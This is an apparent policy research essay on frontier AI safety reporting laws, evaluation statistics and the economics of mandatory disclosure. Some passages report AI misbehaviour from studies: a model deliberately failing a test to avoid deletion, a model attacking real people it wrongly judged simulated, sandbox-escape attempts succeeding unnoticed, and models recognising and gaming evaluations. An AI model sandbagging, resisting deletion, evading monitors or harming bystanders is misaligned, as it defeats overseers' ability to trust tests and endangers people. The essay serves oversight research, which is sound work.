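OpenAI allowed outsiders to make a more detailed comparison. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants of one model: one with every biological safeguard removed, one with only the separate filters switched off, and some with full protection. The fully protected variants refused every request on a test about evading screening. But an early variant with only the filters off rarely refused, although earlier OpenAI models had refused under the same condition. The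 model's own refusal training had evidently stopped working on these requests, and the filters had hidden the fault. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused them all.

The original proposal called for two measurements, but this case suggests that a product with layered protections needs more than two. A developer that tested only the completely unprotected model and the finished product would have found that the first was highly capable and the second refused every test request. Those results would not have revealed that one of the layers was missing.

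There are still no common definitions of terms such as "without guardrails". Bowen and colleagues complained that some Meta models described this way kept refusing requests, and the same problem arises in more recent work by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's results, AISI asked a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach. The version refused in 64% of runs even though its safeguards were off. AISI excluded these refusals and found that 45% of the remaining attempts on the weakest sandbox succeeded without triggering an alarm. If refusals were as common in that sandbox as elsewhere, counting them as failures would cut the figure to about 16%. Readers need to know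 which figure a report gives, because the higher one is a better guide to what the model can do and the lower one to what this version would do when asked.

Some reporting also remains vague. In summarising its tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that the model refused malicious coding requests "at rates comparable to recent Claude models", so readers have to look up the earlier rates to learn roughly how often it refused.

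Other companies disclose much less. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, xAI and Midjourney each scored 14 out of 100, among the lowest totals in the index's history, and disclosed nothing about their models' risks or mitigations, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports. The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, scored in the middle. The index's researchers suggest that major companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little incentive to aim for a high one. If so, a legal minimum would increase disclosure most among the lowest-scoring companies. The 2025 scores came out just before SB 53 took effect, so they cannot show whether the law has had this effect.

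### What a clean record can prove

Developers often report that testers found no way past a protection. How much this is worth depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

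(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The result is the 95% upper bound on the success rate, and it falls slowly:

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest plausible success rate | Successes in a million tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
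| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

If a filter blocks all 300 attacks in a test, the result still can't rule out that it lets through one attack in a hundred. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but testers would need many more attempts to show it.

An attacker can also retry. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The success rate per attempt matters less if the developer closes accounts after a few suspicious requests, so developers should disclose whether they do this when they report on a filter.

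The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, and red-team attempts often are not. Testers might try ten ideas in 30 wordings each. If all the wordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the testers have made ten independent attempts, not 300, and the upper bound is about 26%. The number of attempts is therefore of limited use unless the developer also explains how varied they were.

The formula also assumes that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test. Real attackers can keep trying after the test ends, use methods invented since then, and look for whichever product or setting has the weakest protection. Most of them may be less skilled than a professional red team, but they can copy a more skilled attacker's method. Once a universal jailbreak circulates, the success rate in the original test is no longer a good guide to how often real attacks will succeed. Bowen and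 colleagues therefore treat a post-mitigation result as a lower bound on the harm an attacker could do.

The time that skilled testers need to break a protection can be more informative than a success rate. AISI's testers took minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one generation of models and several hours for a later one, a roughly 40-fold improvement, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. A team that stopped after an hour might well have reported the newer model unbroken, and readers would have to know about the one-hour limit to discount that claim.

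### What a usable report states

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) presents the most detailed standard for such reports, based on consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities, and a grader awards a full point, half a point or nothing for each. The score covers only the reporting, so a developer that candidly described a bad test could get full marks. A high score means that outsiders can judge the evidence, even if the model is unsafe.

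*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to three model reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available. Of the 23 criteria compared, eight were fully satisfied by at least one developer, another eight were only partly satisfied by any developer, and seven were satisfied by none. The sample is small and more than a year old, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was improving. Their examples are still useful because they show how a missing detail can change the meaning of a result.

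A usable report first states the exact version of the model and the mitigations active during the test. Mitigations affect the result even when the model's weights stay the same. Anthropic found that safety instructions on its claude.ai website improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests, so a result from the website may overstate how well the model handles such requests for customers who use it elsewhere.

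The developer should also explain how hard testers tried to draw out the ability, a process researchers call elicitation. Testers can vary the prompts, give the model tools, allow it more computing time, or take the best of many answers. If they try too little, a capable model will look harmless. None of the three developers described their elicitation in full. McCaslin and colleagues accept that some details could help attackers or competitors. They would have the developer show those details to an independent party, which would then confirm in the model report that it had seen them.

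Readers also need to know the number of questions or attempts and how testers scored them. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test with one correct choice per question, which suggested no progress. When SecureBio, which created the test, later had both models pick out every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably hidden the difference, because both models were near the highest score it allowed. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on 33 private questions about biological weapons and published no sample question, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps.

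A score means little without a pass mark, and a developer that chooses the mark after seeing the score can always choose one its model passes. McCaslin and colleagues therefore ask developers to state before testing which scores would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and to report whether they did so. In their hypothetical example, science undergraduates score 60% on a laboratory test. A model that scores lower almost certainly lacks expert skill, while a higher score calls for further tests.

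Human scores are a natural reference point for judging a model's results. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The experts took the virology test in a harder format, so that comparison favours the model.

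STREAM helps least with reporting known failures. Its first version covers benchmarks but leaves out both red-teaming, which is the main way to test a filter, and studies of how much a model helps human users. To let outsiders judge its mitigations, a developer would need to go beyond the standard and report which attacks succeeded, what the attackers obtained, whether it fixed the weakness, and whether anyone repeated the attack afterwards. SecureBio's account of the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra covers most of this in a few sentences. Its final detail is that the updated variant refused every request, and the value of that result depends on the number of requests.

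Finally, a developer must explain how its results led to the decision to release. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* criticises developers for publishing results without explaining why they imply safety, and asks them to say what would change their minds. STREAM has a similar criterion, and none of the three developers in the comparison met it. OpenAI did not publish its internal thresholds in full. Anthropic published a threshold for each test but did not explain what combination of results would have changed its conclusion. Reed and colleagues do not want the thresholds to be binding, because the science is still immature and a developer may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole. A developer could publish them as a guide and explain any departures.

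Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 shows why outsiders need a developer's reasoning as well as its verdict. The company had to decide whether the model could replace or greatly speed up expert weapons researchers. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card, Anthropic concluded that the model still made too many hard-to-catch mistakes, but it was not very confident in this and applied heavy biological safeguards. When a developer is unsure what a model can do, its safety case depends more on evidence that the safeguards work, and outsiders who see only the verdict can't tell that the developer was unsure. The outside assessment of the same decision urged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties and rely more on evaluations run by people.

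STREAM also calls for reporting how long the developer had to interpret the results before release. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model four days later. OpenAI had known the main finding since 30 October, which left time to fix the refusals. A serious problem that first appeared in the final report would have been harder to deal with before release.

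### When the model recognises the test

Even a report that meets all these requirements can mislead if the model behaves differently when tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in an evaluation. AISI found that the pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one test, according to 凤凰网科技. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the study behind this result, also found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

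Figures for evaluation awareness vary greatly with the method. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that when AISI tested Claude Opus 4.6, the model could correctly identify evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. A developer that searched only the model's written reasoning would have concluded that awareness was rare and falling, even though the ability to recognise a test had grown.

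Anthropic now looks inside its models for unstated awareness of being tested. In its automated behavioural audit, it found that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and that this influenced a real choice, in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic said little about how this changed the model's behaviour, or even whether the behaviour got better or worse. Without that information, readers know the audit results are less reliable than they look but not how far to adjust them.

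Evaluation awareness affects tests of ability and tests of behaviour differently. A model might deliberately do badly on a test of ability. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the right answers but submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, though nobody had told it to preserve itself. In a pre-mitigation test, such a score would look like a lack of ability. In a test of behaviour, a model might act well only because it detects signs of a test. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of both deception and evaluation awareness could seem harmless in testing and act differently in use, and that more capable models will probably hide their awareness better. A misuse filter is less exposed to this problem because it only classifies messages.

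The 3/*n* calculation illustrates how test awareness could affect a reported score. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 test runs, so the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour is 0.3%. If, in 96% of those runs, the model considered that it might be in a test, only 40 runs show how it behaves otherwise, and the upper bound based on those 40 is about 7%. This is a pessimistic reading, since a model can consider the possibility of a test and act no differently. Only the developer can check whether awareness changed the model's behaviour, by comparing the results of runs with and without signs of awareness, and it should publish both.

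Believing that it is in a test can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought nothing was real, since a model that is wrong about being in a simulation can do real damage.

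## How can a duty to report bring safety problems to light, and how can it backfire?

A safety report leads to a fix only if someone learns of a problem from it, or from the work of writing it, and has both the power and a reason to act. A duty to report can start this process in at least five ways, each of which can fail at a different point. The duty can also do harm, because a company that must publish whatever it finds has a reason to search less thoroughly for problems.

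### From a report to a repair

A duty to report can reveal problems before anyone outside the company reads the report, because staff must carry out an assessment and look at the results before they can summarise it. Kolt and colleagues expect that such a duty could deter developers from rushing ahead at the expense of safety. They also think regular reporting could make it normal to admit mistakes. But an internal review changes little unless it happens while the company can still delay the release and the person reading the results has the authority to delay it. OpenAI had time to restore GPT-6.2 Astra's missing refusals, but a team that finishes its tests just before launch can only describe the model the company is about to release.

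Once a report is public, outsiders can compare its claims with the model's behavior or with later events. If a developer says its filter stops requests about nerve agents, a researcher who gets such a request through has caught an error. This works only if the claim is specific enough to be wrong and the researcher can test it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that only one of 13 companies, IBM, had published a risk evaluation that outsiders could reproduce. At least six, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, did not disclose how they track versions of their models, so a researcher might not know whether the model on sale was the one in the report.

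Researchers can also get into trouble for looking for weaknesses in AI tools. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) points out that the terms of service of many prominent tools forbid or discourage this work, and that some researchers have been told to redact their findings. People who studied flaws in ordinary software once faced similar barriers, and the conflict eventually led to agreed procedures for disclosing those flaws. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites a proposal for safe harbours that would protect good-faith testers of AI from account suspension and legal reprisal.

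Outsiders can't check claims about internal deployment this way because they can't use the model. They could still examine the developer's account of its safeguards, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* predicts that experts would find weaknesses by doing so. California gave up most of this benefit late in the drafting of SB 53. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments removed assessments of internal models from the public disclosure requirements and left only a confidential summary for the state.

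A false claim or a broken promise can also lead to a lawsuit if the attorney general learns of it. Nobody else can sue under SB 53, so a customer or competitor who discovers that a developer skipped a promised test can only pass the information on. The same late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith.

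The ban on misleading statements might also make companies say less. One objection raised in the discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is that companies are safest if they stop talking about catastrophic risk in interviews and on their websites. The good-faith exemption should ease this worry, and a large developer still has to address the subject in its transparency report. But outsiders learn a good deal from documents that go further than the law requires, such as Anthropic's risk reports, and a cautious lawyer would probably trim those first.

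Employees may know that a company's practice differs from its documents long before a prosecutor does, and a published framework gives them specific commitments to cite. SB 53 protects employees who report violations as well as those who report dangers. It may be very hard to show what the State of California calls a "specific and substantial danger," but ignoring the framework is itself a violation, so an employee who sees the company skip a promised test need not show that the omission put anyone at risk. If the company retaliates and the employee sues, the employee must first show that the report contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for other, legitimate reasons.

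Employees outside safety roles must rely on California's general whistleblower law, and the late amendments removed contractors from the act's protection. Anthropic's exchanges without bioweapon filters were with contractors, so the act would not protect some of the people best placed to notice such a gap.

A regulator that receives reports from several developers can compare them and learn things that no single report shows. If four companies search for universal jailbreaks and a fifth does not mention them, the regulator can ask the fifth whether it searched for them. It can also warn the others when one company finds a weakness they may share. Kolt and colleagues would include near misses in the reports, meaning events that could have caused harm but did not. They note that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 2,000 reports, leaves these out. The state laws mostly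 leave them out too, because three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm.

Developers' evaluations are hard to compare when each developer chooses its own tests. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests a standard rating system, which would help where reviews are similar enough in scope and method. New York is the state best placed to require such a system because it has rulemaking powers that Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes as broad. From 2028, the state's financial regulator must also publish an annual report that includes any changes to the law it recommends. Like California's, this report will present incident data only in anonymous, aggregated form, so customers will not be able to use it to judge which developers are careful.

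### The argument that no duty is needed

Any of these routes could start from a report that a company published voluntarily. The case for a legal duty therefore depends partly on whether companies would publish such reports without one. According to a well-known argument in economics, they would.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller of boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and may keep quiet or be vague, but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, a sensible buyer assumes the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. If the seller says "at least six", the buyer assumes exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Vagueness never earns the seller anything, so the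 seller states the true number.

Suppose four developers have filters that stop 99%, 90%, 70% and 40% of attacks. If all four keep quiet, customers assume each filter stops the average, about 75%, so the two best developers gain by publishing their results. Customers then know that the two silent developers average 55%, so the one at 70% publishes as well. Only the developer at 40% is still silent, and customers can infer that its filter is the worst. Economists call this process unravelling, because silence stops being worthwhile for one seller after another.

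Grossman proves the result for any number of quality levels *q*₁, *q*₂, *q*₃ and so on, numbered in order of the prices *p*₁ < *p*₂ < *p*₃ that informed buyers would pay. The seller names a set of levels that includes the true one. A seller of quality *q*ᵢ can always name that level exactly and receive *p*ᵢ, so it never accepts less. Buyers will not knowingly pay more than a product is worth on average, given what the seller has said. If some sellers received more than their products were worth, others who had made the same statement would have to receive less, and those sellers would name their exact level instead. Every seller of quality *q*ᵢ therefore receives exactly *p*ᵢ, and buyers learn the quality.

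Milgrom (1981) reaches the same conclusion in *Good News and Bad News* with what he calls a persuasion game. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal, but not falsify, any of them. The buyer assumes that the salesman would conceal only very unfavourable data. The salesman's best response is to reveal everything, if communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when something is missing.

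Where Grossman's argument holds, a disclosure law adds nothing to a law against lying. In that case, California could have kept SB 53's ban on misleading statements, dropped the transparency report, and relied on competition to push developers to disclose.

### Why silence is hard to read

The argument depends on several conditions, and AI developers meet few of them.

For unravelling to be complete, buyers have to know that the seller has the information. They can safely assume this of someone selling apples, but a developer that says nothing about a risk may not have tested for it. In the 2025 index, only four of the 13 companies had evaluated risks before release and reported the results at release. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) shows that unravelling stops partway when buyers can't tell whether a firm has tested, because a firm that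 stays silent about bad results looks the same as one that has no results.

Their model can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose that half of all firms have tested their products, and that the expected harm from a product is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Let *t* be the harm that buyers expect from a silent firm. A firm that has tested will publish any result below *t* and hide any result above it. The buyers' expectation is correct only if *t* equals the true average among silent firms, both untested and hiding:

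*t* = [0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (1 − *t*/100) × (*t* + 100)/2] ÷ [0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − *t*/100)]

Solving for *t* gives about 59, so about two in five of the firms that tested keep their results secret. Their results average 79, but buyers can't tell them from the untested firms, which average 50, and so estimate 59 for both. This hurts the untested firms, since buyers think them worse than they are. The untested firms would like to prove that they have nothing to hide, but Polinsky and Shavell assume that no private auditor can establish what a firm does not know. If every firm had tested, *t* would rise to 100 and unravelling would be complete.

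Buyers also have to be able to check what the seller says. Grossman contrasts a count of apples, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world, which is too vague to verify. Much of what developers write about safety is closer to the doctor's claim. When a seller can't prove quality, Grossman's remedy is a warranty, such as a carmaker's promise to pay if its cars break down. But a warranty against an AI catastrophe would be worth little if the damages exceeded everything the developer owned.

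Prices also put little pressure on companies to disclose catastrophic risks. A buyer who finds few apples in the box bears the loss and will pay less. But most victims of a biological attack would not be customers of the company whose model was used to plan it, and a firm that buys a coding assistant has little reason to pay less because the same model can provide dangerous information about virology. Customers do care about many kinds of safety, such as whether an assistant leaks their data, so voluntary disclosure is likely to work better for those risks than for the catastrophic ones that the state laws cover.

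Finally, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has a good reason for withholding safety information. Details of a safeguard might help an attacker, and the 2025 index notes that reporting a risk could lead to lawsuits from customers whom it later harms. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* adds that a developer may also hold back stress-test results because they show that its safeguards are inadequate.

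Even without such complications, people do not interpret silence as the theory says they should. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a laboratory game in which a sender chose whether to reveal private information to a receiver. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were correct. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback on their decisions.

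The finding about feedback matters for AI because safety claims are hard to check against outcomes. A shopper who buys apples every week soon learns what an unlabelled box contains, but someone who reads that a developer's risk of catastrophe is "very low" may never find out whether that was right. Catastrophes are rare, and a model that has not caused one may have been safe or lucky. Regulators and professional evaluators can get more practice by comparing claims with tests, but there are few of them, and the general public is in roughly the position of the receivers without feedback. A duty to report helps the public because it leaves fewer omissions for people to interpret.

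### Why a company might stop looking

These arguments support requiring a company to disclose what it knows, but they don't cover how much it will choose to find out. Economists' main objection to such a duty concerns that choice.

Consider a developer that is deciding whether to run a test. The test costs 1. There is an 80% chance that it brings good news, which is worth 3 to the developer in sales and reputation. There is a 20% chance that it brings bad news, which costs the developer 10 if published. The developer gains nothing and loses nothing if it does not test. If it may withhold bad news, testing is worth

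0.8 × 3 − 1 = 1.4

and the developer tests. If it must publish bad news, testing is worth

0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 10 − 1 = −0.6

and it does not. A rule meant to inform the public about bad results has left both the public and the developer ignorant.

The duty deters only tests that cost between 0.4 and 2.4. Before subtracting its cost, the test is worth 2.4 to a developer that may withhold bad news and 0.4 to one that must publish, so tests costing less than 0.4 are still worth running. Polinsky and Shavell find the same pattern in their more general model. Testing always has some value to a firm under mandatory disclosure, because the firm can adjust its price to what it learns. It has more value under voluntary disclosure, partly because firms can hide bad results and partly because buyers suspect firms that publish nothing, which gives firms a reason to test. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that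 either rule can be better for society, and that this also holds if firms are liable only for negligence. If firms must compensate everyone they harm, whether or not they were careless, the two rules have the same effect because buyers no longer need to worry about the risk. This last result is of little use for harms too large for a company to pay for.

*Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) found mandatory disclosure desirable for sellers, but buyers might need the freedom to keep silent, as when a mining company has surveyed land it hopes to buy. AI developers are sellers, so this result supports requiring them to disclose. But a later paper, *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, shows that the result depends on buyer and seller knowing equally little before anyone investigates. When owners already know more about what they are selling, mandatory disclosure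 no longer gives the best outcome.

Developers usually do know more, because their staff have worked with a model for weeks before a formal evaluation and may have a fair idea of how it will go. Suppose in the example they come to think good and bad news are equally likely. Testing is still worth 0.5 if they can keep the result private (0.5 × 3 − 1), but −4.5 if they must publish it (1.5 − 5 − 1). The duty therefore most discourages the tests that are most likely to find a problem. Sceptical readers could counteract this by treating a missing test as a bad sign, but the experiments suggest many would not.

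Larger penalties for concealment do not necessarily increase disclosure. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who owes buyers damages for hiding an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often as the damages or the chance of being caught increases, plausibly because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller says nothing. This concern is weaker under SB 53, where the state, not customers, collects the penalty.

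The example leaves out at least two things that make testing more attractive to an AI company. One is that evidence of a dangerous ability can also be evidence of a useful one. According to the 2025 index, companies publish capability results because these help to sell their products. A model that is dangerously good at finding software flaws will also interest people who fix them. The damage from publishing such a result may be much less than 10, and if it is less than 7, the developer in the example still tests.

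The example also assumes that the developer can do nothing about a bad result except publish it. Polinsky and Shavell make a similar assumption, because in their model firms decide how much care to take before they learn how harmful the product is. But a developer that finds a hole in a filter can repair it. Suppose the repair costs 4 and the developer can then report, without further loss, that it found and fixed a problem. Testing is now worth 2.4 − 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, so the developer runs the test even though it must publish the result. The state laws allow this because the transparency report is due when the model is released, not when the developer finds the problem. A dangerous ability in the model itself is much harder to remove than a hole in a filter, so the original objection applies more strongly to such abilities.

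Legislators can also reduce the harm developers face from reporting bad news. Kolt and colleagues propose safe harbours that would protect developers from legal liability arising from what they report, and anonymous reporting where a disclosure might damage a company's reputation. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also thought safe harbours could bring risks to light early enough to act on them. They favoured giving detailed information to trusted technical bodies and more general findings to a wider audience. If confidential reporting reduces the developer's loss from 10 to 5, testing is worth 0.4 and the developer tests.

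Keeping reports confidential prevents the public from comparing a company's claims with its model, and employees and customers can't cite a promise that nobody outside the agency has seen. A broad safe harbour might let a company escape liability for a danger it reported but never corrected. A narrower one could stop others from using the report as evidence against the company, but leave the company liable for what it did afterwards.

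### Requiring the test as well

A more direct remedy is to require companies to test as well as to disclose. The developer then can't avoid bad news by not testing, and the publication rule no longer affects whether it tests. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if a government could regulate testing perfectly, it should also require firms to disclose what they find. In the example, the developer loses 0.6 by testing and publishing, so it will test if the expected penalty for not testing is larger. If regulators would catch one violation in ten, a penalty of more than 6 is enough.

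It is hard for regulators to know which tests to require. Polinsky and Shavell illustrate this with American product safety rules. Bicycle manufacturers had to test the brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one, and did not have to test how long the brake cables would last. Mattress manufacturers had to test resistance to a certain flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke was toxic. Frontier models change much faster than these products, so a list of required tests could be out of date before the next release.

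A general duty to test, without a list, leaves the developer free to choose an easy test. Suppose a weaker version of the test in the example also costs 1 but detects the flaw only a quarter of the time. The chance of bad news falls from 20% to 5%. If readers cannot tell the weak test from the strong one, a developer that must publish the result gets

0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 10 − 1 = 1.35

which is almost as much as it would get from running the strong test and hiding any bad result. A duty to test therefore needs to come with a duty to explain how hard the testers tried, or with an outsider who can judge.

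The state laws require testing only indirectly, through the developer's own framework. The transparency report covers assessments "conducted pursuant to" that framework, so a developer that promises a particular test must run it and summarise the result, whether good or bad. A developer that promises nothing specific can still avoid finding out what a test would show. The RAISE Act uses the same phrase (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026), and its requirement to describe the framework "in detail" may make vague promises a little harder to defend.

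A duty based on a company's own promises is weakest against dangers the company has not thought of. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside scoring exercise, gave one developer's framework 0% for identifying unknown risks because the framework mentioned no internal or third-party procedure for finding them. The framework also omitted persuasion and automated AI research without explaining why. A developer could comply with such a framework without ever looking for any of these risks.

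The rules on incidents contain a similar gap. California's deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, so for a developer that does not examine its records, it may never begin. Under New York's "reasonable belief" test, a company cannot ignore evidence it already has, but the test does not require it to collect any. Both states require the framework to describe how the developer identifies incidents, so a company that promised to monitor its systems and then did not would at least have broken that promise.

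The EU comes closest to a real duty to test, because the AI Act requires evaluation regardless of the developer's policy. The code of practice's rules on elicitation and outside evaluators also make it harder for companies that sign it to present a weak test as a strong one.

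## Has mandatory disclosure made other industries safer?

A duty to report can inform the public, but it can also discourage companies from testing, so economic theory does not settle whether it makes products safer. Researchers have measured what happened after legislators imposed such duties on restaurants, water suppliers, factories and hospitals. The results are mixed, and in each case later work has qualified or cast doubt on the most encouraging finding.

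### Research that companies kept to themselves

Arguments for disclosure often start with industries that had no duty to disclose. Bommasani and colleagues draw on the histories of tobacco and fossil fuels in their advice to California. In 1963 the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, an American cigarette maker, wrote in an internal memo that nicotine is addictive. In 1994 the company's chief executive and six others from the industry told Congress under oath that they believed it was not. Smokers and their doctors went without the industry's internal research for three decades, until leaks and lawsuits made it public. In 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states more than $200 billion.

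Exxon's scientists warned managers in the late 1970s that burning fossil fuels would warm the planet, and their projections turned out to be fairly accurate. The company later emphasised the uncertainty of climate science in public. However, it had published some of its research in scientific journals, and scientists elsewhere had reached similar conclusions. Secrecy was probably less of a problem than public statements that did not match its own scientists' findings.

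Bommasani and colleagues use these cases to support their "trust but verify" approach. The two histories show that withholding research can cause harm, but not that a duty to publish would have prevented it. A tobacco company that had to publish its findings might have stopped paying for the research, for the reasons Polinsky and Shavell give. A ban on misleading statements, like the one in SB 53, applies more directly to a company that knows one thing and says another, provided the attorney general can find out what it knew.

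### How disclosure is supposed to work

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examines 18 disclosure policies to find out why some succeed and others fail. It describes a cycle in which the law produces new information, people use it to change what they do, and the company notices and responds. For this to work, people must receive the information when they are making a decision, understand it, and have a real choice. The company must then notice the change in their behavior and have a reason to improve.

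Even when people respond strongly to disclosure, they may not respond in the way legislators wanted. In *The Political Economy of Transparency*, Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) distinguish policies that change behaviour from policies that achieve their aims. If nutrition labels persuade shoppers to buy cookies that are low in calories but high in saturated fat, the labels have changed behaviour without reducing heart disease.

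### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Fung and colleagues' model case is Los Angeles County, which ordered restaurants to display hygiene grades after a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens in November 1997. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but from January 1998 they also issued an A, B or C card to display in the window. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. An A brought in 5% more revenue than a B, whereas revenue had not responded to hygiene before the cards were introduced. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

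The argument depended on the fall in hospital admissions, because higher scores could have come from lenient inspectors as easily as from cleaner kitchens. To isolate the effect of the cards, Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and food-related disorders with other digestive disorders. In 1998, admissions for food-related disorders fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% in the rest of the state.

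Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, collected hospital records going back to 1983 and found another explanation. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California, apparently because of contamination at a single egg ranch, and it was dying down when the cards arrived. Orange County, next to Los Angeles, did not grade its restaurants, yet its salmonella cases fell just as far:

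| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Los Angeles** (grades from 1998) | 25.2 | 23.6 | 21.0 | 20.0 | 16.1 | 11.8 |
| **Orange County** (no grades) | 24.8 | 25.5 | 21.0 | 20.3 | 12.0 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, where no county had changed its grading policy, and found an equally large apparent effect. Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions in Los Angeles had fallen relative to the rest of California, but acknowledged that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not statistically significant.

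The grades may still have had a health benefit. In *The False Promise of Simple Information Disclosure*, Ho and colleagues explain that a few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions, so even improved methods could miss a substantial effect. They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, which still suggest that diners and restaurants responded to the cards. But without clear evidence that admissions fell, it is hard to tell how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens. The Transparency Policy Project mentions some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time.

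Jin and Leslie could also compare mandatory with voluntary disclosure, because some cities in the county took months to make display compulsory. Until then, restaurants there received a card but did not have to display it. Hygiene scores improved almost as much in these cities as where display was mandatory. Grossman's unravelling argument would predict this, but owners may also have improved hygiene because they expected the rule to reach them soon.

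Other governments began adopting restaurant grades before the re-analysis. Nearly 30 jurisdictions have adopted them since 2003, and officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61% of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

### Drinking-water reports

Since 1999, American water suppliers have had to give their customers an annual report that lists contaminants and any violations of drinking-water standards. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people must mail it to every household, while smaller ones need only publish it or provide it on request. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, Bennear and Olmstead (2008) studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003 and found that those required to mail the report reduced their violations by 30–44%. Their *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality* gives a reduction of 40–57% for the more serious health violations.

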